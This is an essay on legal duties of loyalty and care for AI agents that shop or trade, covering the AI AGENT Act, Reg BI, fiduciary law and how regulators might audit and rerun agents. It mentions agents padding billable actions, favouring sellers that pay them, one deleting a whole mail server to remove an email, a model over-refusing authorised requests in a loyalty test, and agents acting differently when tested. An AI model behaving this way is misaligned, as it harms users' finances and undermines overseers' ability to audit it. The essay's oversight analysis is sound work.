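Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, with no co-sponsors, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The committee does not seem to have acted on it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

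The bill's competition provisions would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let people use AI agents of their choice, on the same terms as if they were using the platform themselves. Companies that provide the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the agents would have to meet certain duties.

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers any "custodial user agent", meaning an AI agent that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform. Such an agent may not manage the user's purchases, financial accounts or other online dealings in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The agent also may not cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm or go against her instructions or reasonable expectations. It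 must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records of what it does. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply. Users cannot waive these duties by any form of consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes much the same duties in the bill as introduced.

The ban on benefiting the agent is flawed because the draft defines the agent as software, which gains nothing from a commission. Read literally, the ban would miss the provider's interest in the commission, much as Reg BI's mitigation clause misses conflicts that give no natural person an incentive. A court would probably read the ban to include the provider, since Davis Wright Tremaine treats the duties as falling, in effect, on providers. Adding the words "or its provider" would settle the question.

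The size threshold leaves a bigger gap for trading. Robinhood has too few customers to count as a large platform, so an agent that only traded there would owe its user no duty under the draft. An agent that also shopped for the user on Amazon would probably owe one, and that duty might extend to its Robinhood trades because the clause mentions financial accounts.

The draft lets providers charge users a fee and does not say how to calculate it, so a fee of 10 cents per action would stay lawful. If courts read the ban as covering the provider, charging for an action the user didn't need would violate it. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push companies that now depend on advertising and user profiles towards subscriptions, flat fees or business sponsorship.

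The draft may go too far in another respect. A customer might want to put $500 into options that will probably expire worthless, because she enjoys the gamble and can afford it. If her agent places the trade, a loss is foreseeable, and the draft doesn't let her waive the protection. A court might decide that a loss she knowingly risked is not the kind of harm the bill covers, or that the trade is what she reasonably expected, but the text leaves this open. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the bill as requiring agents "to act in the best interests of users". A duty worded that way would leave more room for what the customer wants.

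### Treating the conflict itself as the breach

Warner's draft forbids conduct that hurts the user, but Lange argues that a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not anyone is harmed. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business from which she personally profits has breached her duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on her judgement when she stands to gain from it. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets its own revenue shape how it trains an agent is disloyal even if the agent's users do well.

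Whether training on user feedback creates a conflict of interest depends on what the developer measures. Lange sees no conflict if the feedback tracks real benefit to users. User satisfaction is an imperfect substitute, and relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the measure is misleading but keeps it because correcting it would reduce engagement. Measures tied to keeping users or earning money from them create a conflict outright, and the number of billable actions is such a measure.

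A developer with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if it can. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect the developer's decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. To neutralise a conflict, Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the agent, having independent reviewers examine the training, and recording the reasons for each important decision. Neutralising a conflict may be harder for a developer than for a financial adviser, whose commission is separate from the advice, because the training of a commercial AI assistant may optimise the same measure that brings in money.

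Lange's rule would help with small overruns that are hard to prove, such as an agent taking 20 actions where 18 would be best. It would be enough to show that the company chose that version of its agent because it brought in more money, without showing that the last two actions were unnecessary.

The rule can't prohibit every commercial motive, since anyone who charges for work gains by doing more of it. Lange accepts this and would let developers make profits and weigh commercial factors, as long as they don't sacrifice users' interests to their own. Similarly, lawyers who bill by the hour owe their clients a fiduciary duty but earn more when a case takes longer. The law allows hourly billing but requires reasonable fees and forbids padded bills. A fiduciary duty on developers could treat pay per action the same way.

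### Whether an agent can be loyal to one person

Cheong and colleagues think current AI agents can't meet agency law's requirement that an agent serve one principal, or several if all of them consent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the company that built a product around it, and the user. Their instructions can conflict, and the user's may come last. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 required its models to follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's and then the user's.

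Giving the user complete priority could be dangerous. An agent loyal only to the user would ignore its developer's safety rules or help her commit fraud whenever she asked. Some legal scholars call such an agent an "AI henchman".

Cheong and colleagues argue that agents fail the other fiduciary duties too. A contractor can estimate what a renovation will cost, but the number of tokens an AI agent uses on one coding task can vary up to 30-fold between runs of the same model, and models' estimates of their own use are too low. Courts judge a doctor's care against what a reasonable doctor would do, but nobody has settled what a reasonable AI agent would do. Agents that solve a problem once may fail at it the next time, and their failures can be bizarre, as when one agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

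Most of this shows that the software can't hold the duty, which supporters of a duty already accept. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues for a fiduciary standard for conversational AI and places the duty on the companies that design and deploy it. Cheong and colleagues themselves cite the Investment Advisers Act as a statute that divides duties among several firms. Some of the failures also have ordinary remedies. A company that can't predict what a task will cost can still cap the bill, or have the agent stop and ask once it has spent $5.

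The risk that a loyal AI agent would break the law for its user is also easier to avoid than it sounds. Agency law has never required human agents to follow unlawful instructions, and a lawyer who refuses to forge a document isn't being disloyal. A statute could let developers keep their safety rules while forbidding them to give agents instructions that serve only the company's revenue.

Some cases would be hard to classify. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent passes over the cheapest seller for a more expensive one that has committed to ending animal cruelty, because that commitment fits the values the developer trained into the model. The developer earns nothing from this, but the user pays more for a cause she didn't choose, and a human agent who did the same would fall short of the duty of loyalty.

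Divided control is a stronger objection, because it also applies to a duty placed on companies. Suppose a travel site tells a model to favour airlines that pay it a commission. The site wrote the instruction, but the developer trained the model to obey instructions like it, so each can blame the other. Lange answers that duties follow control, so whoever sets the training goals owes loyalty in setting them, and companies that share control share the duties. Developers seem to have some control here, because models from different developers responded very differently to the same instruction in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A statute could hold the site responsible for its instruction and the developer for training the model to refuse the worst instructions, but it would need detailed rules on which instructions those are.

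### Cost, competition and the law that already exists

A duty that exposes companies to lawsuits would cost them money, and they might respond by raising prices, refusing risky tasks such as trading, or leaving the market. Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could make the same complaint but work under such duties anyway, and that the AI industry has plenty of money. That reply is fair for OpenAI but weak for a start-up with ten employees. The fiduciary duty on annuity sales kept some firms out of the market, even though it improved customers' returns. Legal and medical services are also expensive, so the comparison does little to ease concerns about prices.

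Owens and Law (2026) take a harder line in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, written for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group. They write that if companies understand their agents too poorly to make them act in good faith, that is a reason not to release the agents, rather than a reason not to regulate them. The argument has force where money is involved, because a developer knows which sellers pay it, even if it may not know why its model chose a particular one. If good faith meant never making a mistake, however, no human adviser could meet that standard.

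*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) makes the best case that existing safeguards already provide most of the protection needed. In one of its examples, an agent tries to buy a rare book after automated pricing has pushed it up to $24 million, but the customer's card company declines the payment and she loses nothing. Customers can set spending limits, and websites can turn away an agent whose purchases lead to too many returns, so the company behind it has good reason to reduce errors. Riedl and Desai (2025) also argue that good voluntary practice can make strict regulation unnecessary. They cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on policing counterfeit goods, though no law required it to, and later won a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany.

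These safeguards stop mistakes that somebody notices, but a user may not notice when an agent pays $450 for something it could have bought for $425. The card works, the price is within her limit, and she has no reason to return the item. Desai and Riedl recognise this problem. They find that computer science's current approach to agents lacks duties concerning loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train for them.

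Under Warner's bill, a shopper could bring her own agent to Amazon, and companies could compete for her by advertising that they take no commissions, but she would still have to believe them. A legal duty of loyalty would make that promise more credible, which is a good reason to combine it with competition. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls the bill's combination of choice and duties "belt and suspenders". A company could also promise loyalty in its contract with users, but *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to limit what users can claim.

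Consumer law already forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosure of connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory cover AI agents. But the FTC cases they describe so far concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, and it is unclear how the FTC would treat an agent that favours its owner.

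Some critics fear that a fiduciary duty would achieve too little. When legal scholars proposed making online platforms fiduciaries for their users' data, opponents argued that the label might pre-empt stronger measures. In response, Lange limits the duty to assistants that people use over long periods and presents it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

### A broker-style duty and a full fiduciary duty

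A law for AI agents could copy Reg BI or go further and create a full fiduciary duty. For a single piece of advice, the two standards would often lead to the same result, as they do for brokers and investment advisers. They differ more when an agent takes many steps on one instruction.

| | Duty modelled on Reg BI | Full fiduciary duty |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Each time the agent recommends something, or acts without asking | Throughout the delegated task |
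| Conflicts of interest | The company may keep most of them if it discloses them and each recommendation serves the user | The company must avoid them or get the user's informed consent |
| Training and settings | Covered only through the recommendations they produce | Covered directly |
| What the company must tell the user | Its fees, its conflicts and the limits of its service | Also any fact the user would want to know for the task |

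The fiduciary column describes roughly what US investment advisers owe their clients. Lange's version is stricter because the company would have to eliminate or neutralise the conflict. Under Warner's draft, consent would not count at all.

Suppose the item in Riedl and Desai's shopping example is a record player, and the seller charging $450, $25 more than the other seller charges, pays the agent's company $20 for each purchase. If the offers were otherwise identical, a broker-style duty and a fiduciary duty would both forbid choosing the more expensive one, even if the company disclosed the payment. Real offers usually differ in other ways. The more expensive seller may deliver sooner, and Goodman warns that a plausible but mistaken guess about what a user wants may be hard to distinguish from favouritism. Under the broker-style duty, the company would need a reasonable basis for thinking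 the faster delivery was worth $25 to the user. A fiduciary would also have to tell the user about the cheaper offer.

Now suppose every seller pays the company $10 per purchase. The company has no reason to favour one seller, but it earns nothing unless she buys something. Her old record player may only need a new needle, which she could buy for $30 at a local shop. If she asks what to do about the crackling sound, the agent can't recommend a new player under a broker-style duty without considering the needle. If she tells the agent to buy a new player, the decision to buy is hers, as in a self-directed trade, and the duty covers at most the choice of model. A fiduciary, however, has to pass on facts the client would want, so if she had told the agent about the crackling a week earlier, it would have to mention the needle before buying anything.

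The terms of Reg BI fit a workplace agent less well. An agent that books appointments at 10 cents per action recommends nothing to the business that pays for it. A broker-style law would have to treat each action as an implied recommendation, as FINRA does with trades a broker makes at its own discretion. It would then forbid look-ups without a reasonable basis, such as fetching the same free time slots twice when nothing has changed, and any series of actions that was excessive as a whole. But it would allow the pricing, and probably a version of the agent that averages 20 actions instead of 18, because the provider could justify nearly every action individually.

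A fiduciary duty would forbid the provider from choosing that version for its extra revenue. It would also require more honesty about prices. Suppose the provider offers a second plan at $2 per conversation, as Salesforce has done. A request that takes 30 actions costs $3 under the per-action plan. If a customer's requests regularly took that many actions, a fiduciary would have to mention the cheaper plan, while an ordinary seller could say nothing about it.

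### When the customer is a business

Reg BI covers only retail customers, so it would not protect a business customer even if Congress extended it to AI agents. The Stanford brief is mainly about consumers, and Warner's draft wouldn't cover an agent that works only inside a company's own booking system. Agency law does protect businesses, because a company can be a principal, but a business has little more control than a consumer over how a developer trains its model.

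Large businesses can protect themselves by demanding contract terms such as a cap on charges, a right to inspect the agent's records, or a refund for repeated actions. A plumbing firm with six employees has little more bargaining power than an individual consumer.

FINRA's suitability rule protects institutional customers, but a broker may leave them to judge whether a recommendation suits them if they can evaluate the risks and state that they will use their own judgement. A law for workplace agents could likewise forbid providers from having their agents take unnecessary actions for any business customer, and let a customer give up that protection only if it had the staff to check the agent's work.

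## How such duties would be enforced

A duty to put users first, whether it binds brokers or developers, needs someone to find breaches and make the responsible company correct them. US brokers already work under an elaborate enforcement system. Regulators designed it for firms whose advice comes from people, so some parts suit AI agents better than others.

### How regulators police brokers

Enforcement begins inside the firm, where FINRA Rule 3110 requires every broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business, with written procedures and a supervisor for each registered representative (an employee licensed to deal with customers). A supervisor might check the day's trades every evening and phone a customer whose account suddenly shows much more trading.

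Brokers must also record what they learn from each retail customer who receives recommendations and what they disclose to that customer under Reg BI. They must keep this information for six years after the account closes or newer information replaces it. The SEC encourages firms to write down their reasons for riskier recommendations but doesn't require a written reason for every one.

Examiners from FINRA and the SEC read a firm's procedures, pull a sample of accounts and question staff. FINRA oversees roughly 3,184 firms and more than 639,000 registered representatives, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). Examiners therefore see only a small share of the advice. Regulators also monitor trading through the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders for US stocks and options from placement to execution.

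If examiners find a serious problem, they can pass it to enforcement staff. FINRA can fine a firm or an individual, order them to repay customers, suspend them, or bar them from the industry. The SEC can sue for penalties, an injunction, and disgorgement, which means giving up the money made from the breach.

### Supervising software instead of people

| Tool | With a human broker | With an AI agent |
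|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Staff read and follow them | Engineers must turn them into instructions, software limits and tests |
| Supervision | A supervisor watches a limited number of people | Software can check every order, but one fault can affect every customer |
| Records | Orders, messages and what staff remember | Potentially every step the agent took, if someone stores it |
| Questioning | Staff must explain themselves | The model can produce an explanation, which may not describe what led to the trade |
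| Fines and repayment | Fall on the person, the firm or both | Fall on the firm and the people who run the agent |
| Suspension or bar | Stops the person working at any FINRA firm | No equivalent, though the firm can withdraw, restrict or retrain the agent |

Of everything enforcement depends on, records should improve the most. A broker's representative may recommend a trade by phone and leave little record of the reasons, while an AI agent's software can save the customer's instruction, the prices the agent looked up and the order it placed.

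Suspension is the sanction that works least well when applied to AI agents. FINRA suspended Charles Malico for six months, which kept him away from customers and cost him income. Withdrawing an agent also protects customers, but it does not penalize the model, and other firms can keep using it. Customers can look up a representative's disciplinary history in FINRA's public BrokerCheck database even after the representative changes employers, but there is no similar record for a model that moves from one broker to another.

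Withdrawing an agent can also be too broad a remedy. If it gives poor advice to retired customers and good advice to everyone else, switching it off takes good advice away from most of its users. A regulator might instead require the firm to bar the agent from certain products, restore an earlier version, or have the developer retrain the model. Retraining to correct one fault can introduce another, so the firm would have to test the new version before customers used it.

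People can still face personal sanctions. A regulator could suspend the manager responsible for supervising the agent, as it can suspend a manager who ignores a rogue employee. But Rule 3110 requires firms to assign supervisors to registered people, and an agent isn't a registered person, so the firm would have to name the agent's supervisor in its own procedures.

### The first lawsuit under Reg BI

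The SEC first sued under Reg BI in June 2022, against Western International Securities, a broker that had sold $13.3 million of L Bonds between July 2020 and April 2021. The issuer had said that the bonds were risky, hard to sell and suitable only for customers with substantial financial resources. According to SEC (2022), many of the buyers were on fixed incomes and had only a moderate tolerance for risk.

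The SEC alleged that Western and five of its brokers had breached the care obligation by not doing enough to understand the bonds and by recommending them to at least seven customers without a reasonable basis for thinking the bonds were in those customers' interests. It also alleged that Western's written policies were inadequate. The case began with a routine regulatory tool, an inspection of the firm by examiners from the SEC's Chicago office.

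The parties settled in July 2024, and Western and the brokers neither admitted nor denied the allegations. SEC (2024) lists the terms:

- Western gave up $34,468 in commissions and fees, plus interest, and paid a penalty of $160,000.
- Each of the five brokers gave up the commissions they had earned on the bonds since Reg BI took effect, plus interest, and paid a penalty of $12,500.
- All six accepted permanent injunctions against breaching Reg BI.

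Western's penalty was 1.2% of the value of the bonds it had sold. The disgorgement covered the firm's earnings from the five brokers' sales, not customers' losses on the bonds, which later became almost worthless. A second seller, Emerson Equity, agreed in August 2025 to a $100,000 penalty and $5,000 in disgorgement and interest (InvestmentNews, *SEC claims California broker-dealer and advisor, biggest sellers of GWG bonds*, 2025). Sums this small would hardly concern a large technology company, but an injunction might, because violating one is contempt of court.

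Western also argued that Reg BI was too vague to give it fair notice of what reasonable diligence required. The SEC tried and failed to have the court strike out that defence, according to The Texas Lawbook, but the case settled before anyone ruled on whether it was right. A broker with a trading agent could make the same argument more persuasively, since brokers have decades of practice in researching bonds and almost none in testing learned agents. Detailed SEC guidance on how to test agents would weaken that argument.

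Perkins Coie's *SEC's First Reg BI Lawsuit Takes Strong Position on Individual Liability* (2022) highlights the SEC's decision to charge the five brokers as well as their employer, Western. If an AI agent had recommended the same bonds, the SEC could have charged only Western and perhaps the people who had approved the agent.

### Massachusetts and Robinhood's app

A Massachusetts case came closer to the problem of agents because it concerned the design of a broker's software. In December 2020 the Massachusetts Securities Division accused Robinhood of encouraging inexperienced customers to trade. The Division's *Consent Order* (2024) describes the features it objected to. Digital confetti appeared on the screen after a customer's first trade. Some new customers received a notification that read "Can't decide which stocks to buy?" and led to a list of the 100 most popular. New customers also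 scratched off a digital lottery ticket to reveal a free share.

About half of Robinhood's customers at the time were first-time investors, and the median account held about $240. More than 200 customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day. Twenty-five of them made 125,790 trades, or about 5,000 each. The order doesn't establish that the app's features caused this trading.

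The state also criticised an automated process that approved customers for options trading. The process had approved people under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience with options, and others whom it had rejected minutes earlier. A human supervisor had signed off on the process, but staff did only limited spot checks of the resulting accounts.

Robinhood sued in 2021 to stop the case, challenging a 2020 Massachusetts rule that makes brokers owe a fiduciary duty to retail customers when they recommend investments. A lower court struck the rule down, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court restored it in August 2023. The court held that the state official who wrote the rule had the authority to do so, and that Reg BI does not prevent a state from setting a stricter standard (Mass Lawyers Weekly, *Securities fiduciary duty rule broker dealers*). The rule covers brokers based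 outside Massachusetts and recommendations made online (Brumme 2024, *SJC Holds Broker-Dealers Serving Massachusetts Customers to a Fiduciary Standard*).

A state could hold a broker's own trading agent to a fiduciary duty without waiting for Congress or the SEC. But like Reg BI, the Massachusetts rule applies only to brokers that make recommendations, so it probably doesn't cover an outside agent either.

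In January 2024 Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million and overhaul how its app engages customers, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Game Over*. The settlement also resolved a separate investigation into a data breach. Robinhood had already dropped the confetti and the scratch-off tickets in 2021. According to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, the company neither admitted nor denied the state's account of the app, and it stressed that the order did not find that the features themselves broke the fiduciary rule or had a bad effect on customers' behaviour.

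Robinhood's description is accurate, and it makes the case more useful as a precedent for agents. According to the order, the state's complaint about the features was that Robinhood had no procedures reasonably designed to supervise them. A regulator could bring the same charge against a broker that let an agent decide how often to review portfolios and never checked whether the extra reviews helped anyone. The regulator would not have to prove that the agent's behaviour caused a particular customer to lose a specific amount.

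### What regulators now ask of firms that use agents

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, which came out on 9 December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In it, FINRA (2025) suggests that firms consider several practices that would also help an examiner:

- storing logs of prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version was in use and when
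- tracking an agent's actions and decisions, and monitoring which systems and data it can reach
- deciding where a person must review the agent's work
- building in limits on what the agent can do
- keeping an inventory of outside vendors' software, including versions, and adjusting vendors' default settings to meet the rules

The report creates no new legal requirements, so ignoring one of its suggestions would not itself break a rule. But a firm that did so might find it harder to show that its supervision was reasonable.

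FINRA also warns that "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions" could lead an agent to optimise decisions in ways that hurt investors. This problem arises when a developer scores a trading agent partly on how often customers return to the app. Such a score might remain in use partly because FINRA's passage on agents doesn't discuss how an agent's developer makes money. In January 2026 FINRA asked firms to describe how they were using agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

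FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms now tell FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope, and that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of letting them work with little human checking. Its suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems.

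That last safeguard is hard to reconcile with the products brokers launched in 2026. An agent without access to a trading system cannot place an order, so Robinhood Agents could not follow the suggestion and still trade for customers. FINRA may have had in mind the agents that firms use for internal work such as summarising documents. If it also meant agents that serve customers, it has implicitly recommended against agentic trading.

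The SEC has been less specific. The SEC (2026) lists AI among the emerging technologies its examiners will look at in the fiscal year that began in October, calling it "super intelligence", as a White House order of 29 September told federal agencies to do. Its announcement doesn't mention agents that trade for customers. The law firm MoFo observes in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) that the new priorities put more weight on protecting firms from AI-enabled attacks, such as faked voices, and less on what firms claim about their own AI.

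The SEC's ordinary priorities may matter more for agents. Almazora reports that Reg BI examinations will focus on which account types firms recommend, how they consider reasonably available alternatives, and whether they weigh costs. An examiner could apply all three to a broker that urges a customer to open an agentic account when a cheap fund would do. Examiners also plan to use AI, and Hunter quotes a law firm's view that they "may simply find more". An AI tool could read thousands of an agent's logs in the time an examiner takes to read a few.

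### Examining an agent paid per action

No regulator seems to have published a procedure for testing whether pay has affected an agent's behaviour, but a hypothetical case shows how one might work. A broker's own agent reviews each customer's portfolio once a week and charges $0.10 per action. The broker also receives order-flow payments when the agent trades.

The examiner starts by collecting the logs and the pay terms. For each review, the log should contain the customer's profile and instructions, the hidden instructions in the system prompt, the model version and settings, every tool call and its result, the orders, and the bill. The pay terms include the broker's contract with the model's developer, its income from order flow, and the bonus plans of the staff who manage the agent. The examiner should also ask for the results of any tests the broker ran to compare versions before a release.

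The examiner can use the logs to calculate each account's turnover rate and cost-to-equity ratio, and the average number of actions and orders per review. Suppose the averages rose from 19 actions to 24 and from 1.1 orders to 1.6 in March, the same month the broker released a new version of the agent. The examiner would have reason to investigate the new version, though a volatile market could also have caused the increase.

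To separate these explanations, the examiner takes 200 reviews from the logs and runs them again in simulated accounts with the same holdings, prices and news. The simulation needs market data for the whole period, not just the data in the log, because an altered agent may look up a share that the original agent never did. The examiner changes one feature of the agent at a time and repeats each run several times, since the same model can act differently on identical input.

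| Version of the agent | Actions per review | Orders per review |
|---|---|---|
| As released in March | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| Without the statement of its fee in the system prompt | 23.8 | 1.6 |
| Without a line asking it to offer a fresh idea every week | 22.1 | 1.2 |
| With the previous model | 20.9 | 1.5 |
| With the previous model and without the "fresh idea" line | 19.1 | 1.1 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the change in actions has a standard deviation of 6 across reviews, the average over 200 reviews has a margin of error of 1.96 × 6 ÷ √200, or about 0.8 actions. Removing the fee statement reduced the average by only 0.2 actions, so the examiner has no evidence that the model responded to its price. The "fresh idea" line and the new model had clear effects, together adding 4.9 actions ($0.49) and half an order per review.

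The examiner still has to find out whether customers got better portfolios for the extra money. Independent reviewers could judge the portfolios against each customer's profile without knowing which version produced them. If they found 90% suitable under the old version and 97% under the new one, the broker could argue that the extra work was worth paying for, but if they found 90% suitable under both, customers paid more for the same quality.

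The last step is to trace the gap to a decision. Release records might show that the broker's staff compared the two models, saw no difference in quality, and chose the one that brought in more revenue. That would be strong evidence that the broker had put its own interest first. The records might instead show that the staff chose the new model because it made fewer arithmetic errors, and that nobody noticed the extra actions. The broker would then have a supervision problem but probably not a loyalty problem.

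Deleting lines from the system prompt would not reveal whether the new model's developer had trained it in a way that favoured more steps. The examiner could run several developers' models in the same software to see whether 24 actions is unusual. Only the developer could explain why its model takes more steps than the others.

### Audits of bills and tests of loyalty

Outsiders can check some things without a regulator's powers. The audit of token bills that Artola Velasco and colleagues designed needs only a series of queries to the provider. The auditor keeps a running score, which tends to rise when the provider reports more tokens than an honest run should produce. If the score starts at 1, never goes below zero, and stays level on average when the provider is honest, then an honest provider's score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the audit runs. The auditor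 can therefore stop and accuse the provider as soon as the score reaches 20, without exceeding that 5% chance of accusing an honest one.

An audit like this detects false token counts but not padded answers, which the test by Chen and colleagues sometimes catches. Neither method can replace the examiner's reruns, because neither checks whether a particular step was necessary.

Loyalty is harder to test, but Greenwood (2026) tried to test it in *Loyal Agent Evals*, for Stanford University's Loyal Agents Initiative. The test gives a model a contract setting out its duties to the user, along with a file of what the user has authorised, such as spending limits and approved sellers. It then presents 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and seven businesses. Fixed programs check specific points, such as whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm a purchase, and a second language model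 judges the whole response.

In April 2026 the judge passed gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It failed mostly because it was too cautious and refused requests the user had authorised. A customer might find such refusals irritating but would at least notice them.

The test provides little evidence about how agents handle conflicts of interest. Only three scenarios, two consumer and one business, gave the agent a reason to favour a seller that paid it. The model passed all three, but an agent that took the bribe half the time would pass all three one time in eight. The results do not cover how many actions the agent took. Greenwood also had not yet measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs, and presents the pass rates as applying to these scenarios, not to agents in general. The scenarios and code are public,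 so a regulator could add cases about excessive trading and test newer models, though developers could also train their models to pass the test.

### Claims by customers and reports of incidents

When the SEC adopted Reg BI, it said that the rule gives customers no new right to sue. Customers can still bring state-law claims for negligence, breach of contract or breach of fiduciary duty. They usually do so in FINRA's arbitration system, where a broker must appear if a customer demands it. The arbitrators may treat FINRA's rules as evidence of how a careful broker behaves. They rarely explain their awards in writing, so other customers and brokers might learn very little from even a successful claim over an agent's trades.

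A developer that isn't a FINRA member doesn't have to take part in this arbitration. A customer seeking compensation from OpenAI or Anthropic would generally have to rely on consumer protection law or her contract, and the contract probably wouldn't help much. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none committed the provider to defined duties of loyalty or care. All four made the user bear most of the risk of relying on the product, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change this.

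Greenwood proposes that companies which build agents on top of these models write specific duties into their own contracts. A company might promise not to let a seller's payment influence a purchase without telling the user. Some firms that sell software to lawyers already accept limited duties of this kind because lawyers must protect their clients' confidences. Such a specific promise would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, since the user would only have to prove that an undisclosed payment had influenced the purchase. But a company that expected to break the promise could leave it out of its contracts.

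Regulators also learn of problems from the firms themselves. Under FINRA Rule 4530, a broker that concludes it has broken the securities rules must report this within 30 days if the breach had a widespread effect or involved a system failure that affected many customers. If an AI agent had traded excessively in thousands of accounts, the broker would very likely have to report it after discovering the trading. Brokers also send FINRA statistics on written complaints every quarter.

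Developers have no comparable duty to report unnecessary trades. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it covers catastrophic risks, not padded bills. A reporting rule for agents could require a developer to tell brokers and other deployers when it finds that a model version takes unnecessary actions, since the problem might affect every firm that uses that version.

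### Where enforcement would be hardest

Regulators would often lack proof of intent, which would usually rule out fraud charges and their heavier consequences. They could still bring a case for poor supervision if the firm had no reasonable way of noticing that its agent had started taking more actions.

The losses could also be too small for any one customer to pursue. In the invented case, a weekly overcharge of $0.49 costs a customer about $25 a year, which is probably less than the fee for filing an arbitration claim. With 200,000 customers, the broker would collect $5.1 million a year. Class actions let customers pursue such losses together. FINRA's rules stop brokers from using arbitration agreements to block class actions, but many technology companies' terms do block them.

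A public agency can add up losses across consumers, which individuals can't do. The FTC has long said that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, one of the things it must prove to call a practice unfair. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, however, the FTC has had a harder time winning refunds for consumers. Clear authority to order repayment would therefore matter in any law that relied on the FTC to police developers.

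Getting the evidence may be harder still. When a customer connects an outside agent to a Robinhood account, Robinhood can see the price look-ups and the orders, but the developer or deployer holds the system prompt and the record of how the model decided on those actions. FINRA can demand documents from Robinhood but has no such power over OpenAI. The SEC can subpoena other companies in a formal investigation, but it would need a reason to open one, and the evidence for that might be in the logs it couldn't see. With a built-in agent, a broker can solve much of this by insisting on a contract that gives it and its regulators access to the records. For outside agents, only a law binding developers would be sure to work.

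Even complete logs are less useful once the agent has changed. The SEC settled with Western more than three years after the last bond sale in its complaint. Over the same period, a developer might replace a trading agent's model several times and stop running the old ones. An examiner could then read what the agent had done but couldn't rerun it with different instructions. A rule could require developers to keep for six years every version that had traded for customers, matching the retention period for Reg BI records. Storing a model costs little compared with training it, though keeping it able to run takes more effort. A regulator that ordered a firm to fix one version would also have to make sure the next one didn't reintroduce the fault.

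Agents may also behave differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an agent could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Language models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and a simulated account with an implausible name or a frozen clock would make this easier. An agent that trades less when it appears to be being tested would pass the reruns and still overtrade for customers.

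Examiners can make this harder by replaying real customers' requests and by opening ordinary accounts that the firm doesn't know about. They can also compare the simulation with the logs. If the released agent averages 24 actions per review for customers but only 19 when the examiner reruns the same reviews without changing anything, then either the simulation is a poor copy or the agent is treating it differently from real use. The examiner cannot rely on the other reruns until the firm explains the gap.
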